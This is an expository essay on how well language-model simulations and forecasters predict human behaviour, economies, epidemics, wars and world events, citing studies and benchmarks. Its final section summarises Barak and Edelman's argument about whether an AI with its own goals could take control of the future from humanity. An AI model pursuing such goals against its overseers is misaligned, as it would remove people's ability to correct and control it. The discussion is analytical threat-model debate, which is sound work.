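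In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested how often this happens. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate messages or none, then reported their beliefs, support for climate policies and what they did for the environment. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from a profile. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for ordinary regressions. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the rank correlation between realism and accuracy about effects was only 0.10.

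More realistic prompts sometimes made estimates of the treatment effect less accurate. Li and Ji looked for the best prompt using only participants who had seen no message, as a researcher with an untried policy would have to. The most realistic prompt, which included examples of how similar people had answered, increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error for environmental action rose from 8 points to 44.

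Actions were the hardest to simulate. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with environmental action (0.11). The correlation was 0.39 among the people GPT-4o-mini simulated, and it rose to 0.75 with one of the prompts. The simulated people acted on their opinions far more consistently than real people do. This is a serious fault for forecasting societies, because forecasters usually want to know what people will do.

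The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji fitted them to real answers from the same kind of data. Larger language models might also have made smaller errors. But two further experiments, one in 12 countries and one in 27, also showed no consistent link between realism and accuracy about effects. The arithmetic in the tax example applies to a model of any size.

### Predicting one person's answers

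The most encouraging result on simulating individuals comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues. They interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, gave the transcripts to GPT-4o and had the model answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as each of those people. Hullman and colleagues report that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

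Park and colleagues calculated the 85% by dividing the simulation's accuracy by each person's own consistency, because people change some of their answers when researchers repeat a questionnaire two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the simulation gets 68% of the answers right, the score is 68/80, or 85%.

The division is fair, because nobody should expect a forecaster to predict an answer that the person would not give twice. But a simulation can score well just by giving the most common answers, much as a forecaster in the Dutch contest could be right about most people by predicting no births. Researchers have to compare the twin with a simulation that lacks the personal information to find out how much that information contributes.

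Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at Columbia University in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of Americans who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 answered as each person's twin. The table compares the twins with versions that received less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error, measured as a share of the answer scale.

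| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, so an accuracy of three quarters is less impressive than it sounds. Using more than 500 answers instead of 14 facts hardly changed the twins' accuracy, but it improved the correlation, meaning that they became somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. Still, a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to an R² of about 0.04, close to the median of 0.03 for the 484 outcomes in the Fragile Families data.

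People's inconsistency explains only a little of this. If their answers to a question correlate at 0.6 with their own answers a few weeks later, a forecaster who knew everyone's stable opinion exactly would still predict their answers with a correlation of about 0.77, the square root of 0.6.

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they correlated each person's real and simulated answers across questions. If almost everyone answers about 1, 4 and 7 to three questions, a model that gives those answers for every person will have a correlation near 1 on that measure. Peng and colleagues correlated the real and simulated answers to each question across people. That model would do no good on this second measure, because its answers don't vary from person to person. The second measure is the relevant one for predicting who will vote for a candidate or withdraw money from a bank.

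Averages over the twins were not very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from polling about ten people.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues traced the errors to five distortions. The twins were too alike, and their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed on average by 0.252 from its human counterpart's, by 0.175 from those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information, and by 0.132 from those of a simulation given only the demographic facts. The twins therefore also stereotyped, relying more on age, party and income than on the hundreds of personal answers in the prompt.

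The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. A forecaster who tested such a simulation only on graduates would overestimate its accuracy for everyone else. The people the twins represent worst include those at the political extremes, who may matter most in a period of unrest.

The remaining distortions pushed answers in particular directions. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and objected less to hiring by algorithm. They also correctly answered factual questions that people got wrong, and did not show some well-known errors of judgement. The twins showed the expected strong tendency to accept a default, the option people get if they do nothing, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues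 suspect that the classic result was in the training data.

### How errors add up when simulated people interact

A small error per person may not matter in a large population. Suppose 1,000 simulated people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, and each answer is typically off by 20 points in a random direction. If the errors are independent, the average will typically be off by 20/√1000, or about 0.6 points.

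But simulated people who run on the same model share its biases. If every answer is 2 points too high, the average will also be 2 points too high, no matter how many people the forecaster simulates.

Influence can make a shared error grow. Suppose that in each round everyone forms a new opinion by giving a weight w to the group's current average and 1 − w to their own fixed view, which the simulation has right. The model then adds its 2 points again. The error in the average follows the rule

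new error = 2 + w × old error

| Round | w = 0 (no influence) | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | w = 1 (only influence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 40 |

If w is below 1, the error levels off at 2/(1 − w), which is 4 points for w = 0.5 and 20 points for w = 0.9. If people only follow each other (w = 1), the error keeps growing until opinions reach the end of the scale. The size of a simulation's error therefore depends on how strongly people hold to their own views, which language models may also misjudge.

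Copying can also stop random errors from cancelling. If everyone copies the first 30 people, the average will typically be off by 20/√30, or 3.7 points, no matter how many people follow. The simulated listeners in the repetition of Music Lab came close to this level of copying when they ran on the small model Gemma 3 4B.

### One step of a changing opinion

The calculation assumes a simple bias in one direction. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, measured the errors models make in a single round. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Each participant then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. Six models simulated every participant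 from a profile and the same comments.

When the models received each person's actual starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant leaning in either direction. Their errors for individuals were still considerable, ranging from 0.64 steps for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones, but by smaller amounts. Most of the models gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. None of the models could predict which comments people would find convincing. Real people disagreed widely about this, while the models ranked the comments much more consistently.

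When the models had to generate the starting opinions themselves, they failed to simulate either those opinions or the updates that followed. Personality and demographic profiles did not help. Pohl and colleagues warn that this could cause what they call simulation drift in simulations that run for many rounds. Even if the first round starts from real opinions, the second starts from simulated ones, and the models work only when they are given real ones.

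A bias towards neutral opinions would compound differently from a bias in one direction. If every round moved each opinion 10% of the way towards neutral, ten rounds would remove about 65% of the original disagreement. Opinions in a simulated country would converge, while the real country might be splitting into hostile camps.

### Games over several rounds

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared whole groups of language models with published human results. He tested twelve open models, with at most 32 billion parameters each, in over 9,000 runs. In one game, four players each receive 20 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group receives 1.6 points but the contributor loses 0.6. Human players typically start by contributing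 about half of their points, and over ten rounds this falls to around 15% as they notice others holding back.

Eight of the eleven models with enough runs came within ten percentage points of the human figure in the first round, but none did in the tenth. Contributions ended higher than they started in seven of the models, ended exactly where they started in three, and fell in only one. A much older kind of simulation, in which players followed a simple rule for matching what others had given, did better. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, close to the human pattern, and it required almost no computation.

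In experiments with people, the option to punish others raises contributions. In the simulations, it significantly lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison, so a planner who relied on those four would have rejected a rule that raises contributions among people.

Some results depended on details that should not matter. In a repeated game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or exploit the other, reversing the order of the two options reduced cooperation among players run by Qwen3-14B by 58 percentage points. But such changes in presentation made a significant difference in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes in content, such as telling players that they were selfish, made a significant difference in 56 of 111, and one might expect them to affect people too.

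Bin Tareaf also tested whether the models were working out their choices or repeating published results. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earns more points than accepting it. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were still following the result from the ordinary game. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason at length before answering used the correct threshold.

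These models are small, and larger ones might better track how play changes over a game. But the benchmark shows that when a model matches people well in the first round, which is what a survey tests, this is little evidence that it will match them in the tenth.

### Advisers and leaders

Simulations of small-group deliberation have given better results. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments in which hundreds of real groups had discussed a decision, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. One experiment described the same options in terms of lives lost or lives saved, another varied the number of deaths in a military incident of unclear intent, and the third varied who had proposed an agreement. Zhu and colleagues gave each simulated member a profile and a role, and let the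 members exchange messages.

The simulated groups got the direction of the effect right in five of six comparisons. This is promising but not conclusive, because random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The clearest success was that describing the options as losses made both real and simulated groups more willing to take risks. In the other two experiments, members of the simulated groups ended up agreeing with each other more than members of the real groups did.

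Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict which people react most strongly to a treatment. It agreed with the human data in 91 of 108 combinations of treatment and personal characteristic, but in all 91, neither showed a significant difference. The simulation missed every significant difference in the human data. The simulated participants could therefore help choose a message for the average person, but there was no evidence that they could help match messages to different people.

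### Newer models and specially trained ones

Forecasts of average effects have clearly improved with better models. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked two models to forecast 24 effects from a large study of emotions and gender. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.07 with the results, and GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.89, about the same as the 0.87 for 119 human experts. Vivalt's results suggest that later models can also forecast average effects well in economics.

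Newer models have helped much less with simulating individuals. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of them beat GPT-4.1 overall. The best setting raised the correlation only from 0.197 to 0.232. Pohl and colleagues found that the lighter, faster Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as the more powerful Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly better than GPT-5.2. Within the same family, however, larger models beat smaller ones.

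One reason may be that AI companies train models to be knowledgeable and reasonable, which people often are not. Another is that the prompts may not contain the information that determines a person's answer. The regressions that Li and Ji fitted to real answers made errors of 23 to 24 points when predicting individuals, nearly as large as the language models' errors. Even a much better language model might not make much smaller errors using the same profiles, although regressions can miss patterns that a more flexible method would find.

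Special training has had mixed results. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 social science experiments brought its predicted distributions of answers 26% closer to the human ones in new experiments. But the twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, perhaps because Centaur's underlying Llama model is weaker. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' own earlier answers also did no better than the ordinary version.

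### Correcting simulations with real people

Hullman and colleagues argue that no amount of past success can guarantee an unbiased simulation in a new setting. They recommend measuring the bias on a small sample of real people and subtracting it:

corrected effect = simulated effect for everyone + (real effect in the sample − simulated effect in the sample)

Suppose a simulation predicts that a policy will raise savings by 8% overall. In a trial with 500 real households, savings rise by 4%, but the simulation predicts 7% for those households. Subtracting this 3-point overestimate from the overall prediction gives a corrected prediction of 5%.

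Correcting the simulation with data from real people makes its errors much less dangerous, but it requires a real trial, which is impossible for a coup or a war and slow for most policies. Once there is a trial, the simulation may also add little. When Zhu and colleagues used a quarter of the human data for the correction, the typical error in their individual experiments fell from 0.224 to 0.112. But the average error was 0.086 using the same real people alone, and 0.085 using the best method of adding the simulated answers. A simulation ought to help most when the sample of real people is unrepresentative, but in that case adding it reduced the error in only 41% of 120,000 trials.

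## Forecasting records for economies, epidemics and world events

Nobody can run trials on recessions, pandemics or wars, so the best evidence of how predictable they are is the record of forecasts that people, simulations and AI systems made before anyone knew the outcome. Good forecasters clearly beat simple rules over weeks and months, but most of their advantage disappears within about five years. AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months, but nobody has tested them over much longer periods.

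### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some studies use Brier's original version, which is twice as large for yes-or-no questions.)

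Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The day before the US Senate elections of November 2026, they gave the Democrat in Iowa a 52% chance of winning, while prices on the betting site Polymarket implied 43%. He won, so the squared error was 0.48², or 0.230, for the superforecasters and 0.57², or 0.325, for Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. These averages assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where officials were still counting votes. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, and 16 races is a small sample.

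Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. Suppose 5 of 100 countries have a coup in a given year. Someone who gives every country a 5% chance scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about any of them. A better forecaster gives eight countries a 40% chance, three of which have coups, and gives the other 92 a 2% chance. Her score is 0.0384. To see how much her knowledge was worth, we can calculate her skill relative to the simple rule:

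skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

Her skill is 0.19. When the baseline is the average rate of the event, as here, skill is the same as R².

The right baseline for judging a forecast depends on how far ahead the forecast is made. This week's hospital admissions are a hard baseline to beat when forecasting next week's, but the average of past winters is probably a better baseline for next winter's. A forecaster can also look skilful just by answering late, when the outcome is almost known.

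### Economies

In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published the first agent-based model that could compete with standard models at forecasting a whole economy. They used national accounts, census data and business statistics to simulate Austria, with millions of people and firms in more than 60 industries. The model forecast growth, inflation and household spending in the 2010s, from one quarter to three years ahead, about as well as two standard kinds of model. One kind predicts each economic quantity from recent values of several quantities, and the other assumes that households and firms plan rationally for the future. In 2025 Poledna, Cars Hommes and colleagues published a Canadian version, CANVAS, which was also competitive with standard models.

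In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found that statistical models, models with rational planners and the Federal Reserve's own staff had all predicted very little of the variation in American growth and inflation during the calm years before the financial crisis. Forecasters also miss most recessions. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 and found that the average private forecast had predicted only five of them by April of the year before.

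Poledna and colleagues tested their model on years in which Austria had no deep recession, so the test could not show whether simulating millions of actors helps to predict one. In ordinary years, this detail added little accuracy. It may be more useful for comparing policies, because a model with separate industries and households can represent a tax or a lockdown that affects only some of them.

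### Epidemics

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups. In 2022, Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated the forecasts of deaths. About two thirds of the 27 regularly submitted models were more accurate than a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at the latest weekly figure. The most consistently accurate forecasts came from an ensemble that combined different groups' models, rather than many runs of one model. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for those one week ahead.

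Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow cases by a few weeks. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that most models forecasting cases one to four weeks ahead beat the baseline overall, but did worst when cases were changing fast. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed forecasts, the ranges meant to contain the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

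Small errors in the growth rate explain part of this. Suppose cases grow by 30% a week and a forecaster expects 10%. The forecast is 15% too low after one week and 74% too low after eight. People also change their behaviour as an outbreak grows, partly because of the forecasts.

AI has begun to improve forecasting models. In 2025 Google researchers described a system in which a language model wrote, tested and revised forecasting programs. Fourteen of these programs beat the ensemble forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, at predicting COVID-19 hospital admissions. The forecasts still covered only a few weeks ahead, and the researchers tested the programs on past data. A live season would be a stricter test.

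### Wars

The conflict early-warning project ViEWS has run two prediction contests. In the first, entrants forecast changes in the number of deaths from fighting in African countries between October 2020 and March 2021, two to seven months ahead. Their forecasts were compared with a baseline of no change. Combining the entries gave better predictions than the average entry. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, the kind of event that forecasts based on recent violence are likely to miss.

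Recent fighting predicts further fighting very well, so a model can score highly by predicting more fighting in countries already at war. Predicting which peaceful country will see fighting next is much harder, and Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this the hard problem of conflict prediction. They found that the topics in newspaper articles help somewhat.

The second contest covered July 2024 to June 2025, and entrants had to give a probability for each possible death toll. One baseline used the deaths in a country's last twelve months as the range of possible outcomes. It does well in long wars but can't predict a new one.

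### Experts over five and twenty-five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing political experts in the 1980s. He had noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the Cold War (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He collected more than 80,000 probability judgements from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. On average, the experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving every outcome equal odds, and less accurate than simple rules that extended recent trends. Their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

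Tetlock later ran the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. The top 2% of its volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than other volunteers were 100 days ahead. Skill can therefore greatly extend how far ahead people can make useful forecasts, but most of the questions closed within a year.

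Some things change so slowly that longer forecasts might be possible. Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists beat other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

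This is some of the only direct evidence of skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, but it rests on very few events, because few countries have acquired nuclear weapons since 1988. A single additional event could change the result. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

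### AI systems catch up with professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus has compared AI systems, which it calls bots, with professional forecasters since 2024. Both teams answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. For each question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. One overconfident mistake can lose many points. If the bots gave a 1% chance to something that happened and the professionals gave it 50%, the bots lose 391 points on that question. The table shows the average scores from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts them into the typical difference between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened.

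| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Bots' probability for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

In summer 2026, ten professionals led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result is compatible with a modest lead for either side. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and bots took four of the top ten places, compared with one in the spring.

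Bots have also risen in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, a general model with a standard prompt, came 37th out of 551 in summer 2025. A more specialised system came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup on 20 August. AI systems finished first and second in September, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) notes that no AI had won before. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

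The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison, although it attracts more attention. The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as skilful, whereas averaging ten forecasters on each side removes some of the luck.

### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests AI systems on two types of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from records such as share prices and conflict statistics, and takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

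The models matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system, the top one, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which had been the harder type for AI. In a preliminary ranking for dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

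However, the human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard different questions are. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after this adjustment. On this scale, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The humans' forecasts did not change, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder. Cassi's index in August was 76.6. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

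Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some market questions are not novel problems that need judgement, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices that the model had seen. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but the objection about prices is serious.

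*The Copier Line*, a further analysis by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price on market questions. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. This comparison is a little harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the questions. Even so, about three quarters of the ranked entries would have scored at least as well by submitting the older price unchanged.

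The two exceptions, Cassi and the superforecasters, both beat the newer price in tests without the correction. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. Other people had already named both as leaders, so they were not simply the luckiest of 527. The market price is therefore probably not the best possible forecast, though it is close enough that few systems improve on it.

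Traders' profits are another test of whether a forecaster can beat the market price. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one company founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how many other systems lost money, since their owners have less reason to talk about it.

### Reasoning, information and aggregation

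Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes forecasting as a test of finding information, modelling the world and judging uncertainty. A contest score combines all three, and most leading systems also average several forecasts. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, gets forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. Some experiments do vary one part at a time.

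ForecastBench ran its own basic models on the same market questions with and without the market price. According to Dominus, they scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. These models lacked the search tools of the contest entries, so the result exaggerates how much a good system depends on the price. It still suggests that a system's record on questions with a market is weak evidence of its accuracy where no market exists.

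More reasoning also improved forecasts in the spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, which tested eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting with the same instructions. All eight scored better at the higher setting. Changing the service that searched for news made no clear difference.

Averaging forecasts helps only up to a point. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Wilson found that in the summer the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, but all 274 together scored −12.08. Including bad forecasters makes the average worse, and averaging cannot remove mistakes that the models share. When leading models predicted matches at a football tournament, their predictions agreed with one another far more often than they were correct, so a majority vote did not improve accuracy.

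Bots were already searching the news and pooling their forecasts in 2025, when they were 20 points behind. Better underlying models therefore probably explain much of the improvement since then, although the programs around them have improved too. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models without forecasting programs are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

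### When most forecasters are wrong in the same direction

Pooling forecasts also fails when almost everyone makes the same mistake, as happened with forecasts of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

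Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts on the same panel were lower, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening within the year at 5%.

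Todd attributes his errors partly to his choice of trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued and even accelerated. These misses count more as one large failure than as many separate ones, because a single unexpected acceleration can make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low.

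However, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or total output by now. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But the survey's largest errors were also underestimates, by 13 percentage points on a test of computer use and 20 on a test of hacking.

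This kind of bias may also affect forecasts on other important subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. A long record of good forecasts on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that forecasters can predict the rare changes that matter most.

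### Longer horizons and possible actions

The Metaculus questions resolve within months. ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead on its dataset questions, but it began in July 2024, so even its first three-year forecasts will not resolve until July 2027. No AI system yet has a record comparable to the five-year forecasts in Tetlock's first study, let alone the 25-year ones. Researchers could get evidence sooner by training a model only on text from before, say, 2000 and asking it about the years since. They would have to ensure that its training data contained no later text.

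There is also little evidence that AI can predict the results of different actions, which anyone steering a society needs to do. Such predictions are conditional forecasts, or estimates of how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind superforecasters.

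Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Alexander asks, for example, whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps them win. An AI could make a separate forecast for each combination of other relevant facts, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people to forecast, but a machine could do it with little computation. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

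### What equal scores mean

Equal scores for humans and AI could mean that both have reached the predictability ceiling for the information they share, or that both fall short of it by similar amounts. The bots' score hardly changed between spring and summer 2026, as one would expect near a ceiling, but two seasons with such wide margins of error are too little evidence that progress has stopped. Easy questions can also hide differences in skill. Half of the market questions in ForecastBench had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room for one good forecaster to beat another.

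The two explanations predict different things about individual questions. If both forecasters had reached the ceiling using the same information, they would give the same probability for every event. If they disagree, averaging their forecasts must improve the score, by an amount that follows exactly from the Brier formula:

Brier score of the averaged forecasts = average of the two Brier scores − (average squared difference between the forecasts) / 4

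Suppose humans and AI both score 0.10 and their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging the forecasts would improve the score to 0.10 − 0.04/4, or 0.09, so neither could have reached the best score possible with their combined information. Metaculus has the data for this test because both teams answer the same questions. ForecastBench will have it only once new human forecasts overlap with those of the AI systems.

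Agreement between forecasters would be harder to interpret, because two forecasters who copy the same market price will agree even if the price is wrong. Better evidence for a ceiling on accuracy would come from testing several further generations of AI on new questions, with more computing power and more private or recent information. If they all got the same score, chance would probably account for most of the remaining error. If they forecast better than the human professionals of 2026, those professionals were not at the ceiling.

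Alexander describes a way to measure a limit on forecasting accuracy directly. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and observe the whole distribution of outcomes, which is impossible with history. If one side wins 70% of the replays from a certain position, the best expected Brier score for predicting the winner is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and a forecaster who averages 0.23 on such positions is 0.02 worse than the limit. Researchers can also change one decision and replay the game to see what it caused. They can infer little about the limit in politics from the limit in a game, but these tests could show whether people and AI systems with equal scores are equally close to a known limit.

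## Arguments about whether limits on prediction would limit an AI's power

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans over a few months, but they may never do much better than anyone else over ten years. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that this long-range limit would greatly restrict an AI's power. They are replying to the fear that an AI with its own goals could take control of the future from humanity. Their argument has four steps.

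1. People would not face such an AI unaided. They would have other AIs that do jobs whose results can be checked on their own merits, such as writing software or designing a bridge. Barak and Edelman call these short-term AIs. A long-term AI would pursue strategies over years, which nobody can judge with confidence until they have played out.
2. Large social systems are hard to predict, and forecasts get worse with distance. Beyond some horizon, the most sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
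3. Extra intelligence therefore helps most at middle distances. Very near events are often easy for everyone, and nobody can forecast very distant ones.
4. Long-range strategy depends on distant events, so it is where an AI would gain least over humans with short-term AIs.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser can recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the humans can see the reasoning and check the result. The AI chief executive would have a large advantage only if its best plans were too complicated to explain. A chess program may sacrifice its queen based on an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman think such a tree would be of little use in business, because its branches soon depend on events that nobody can foresee.

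They also expect long-range strategy to be hard to learn by trial and error. If each action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, about 35% of attempts avoid one for ten actions, but only about one in 38,000 does for a hundred. Unlike a chess program, a company cannot return to an earlier position and try something else.

### Swedish test scores

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's average scores on the army's entrance tests, grouped by occupation. The table gives the scores in standard deviations above the average for all men tested.

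| Occupation | Test score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
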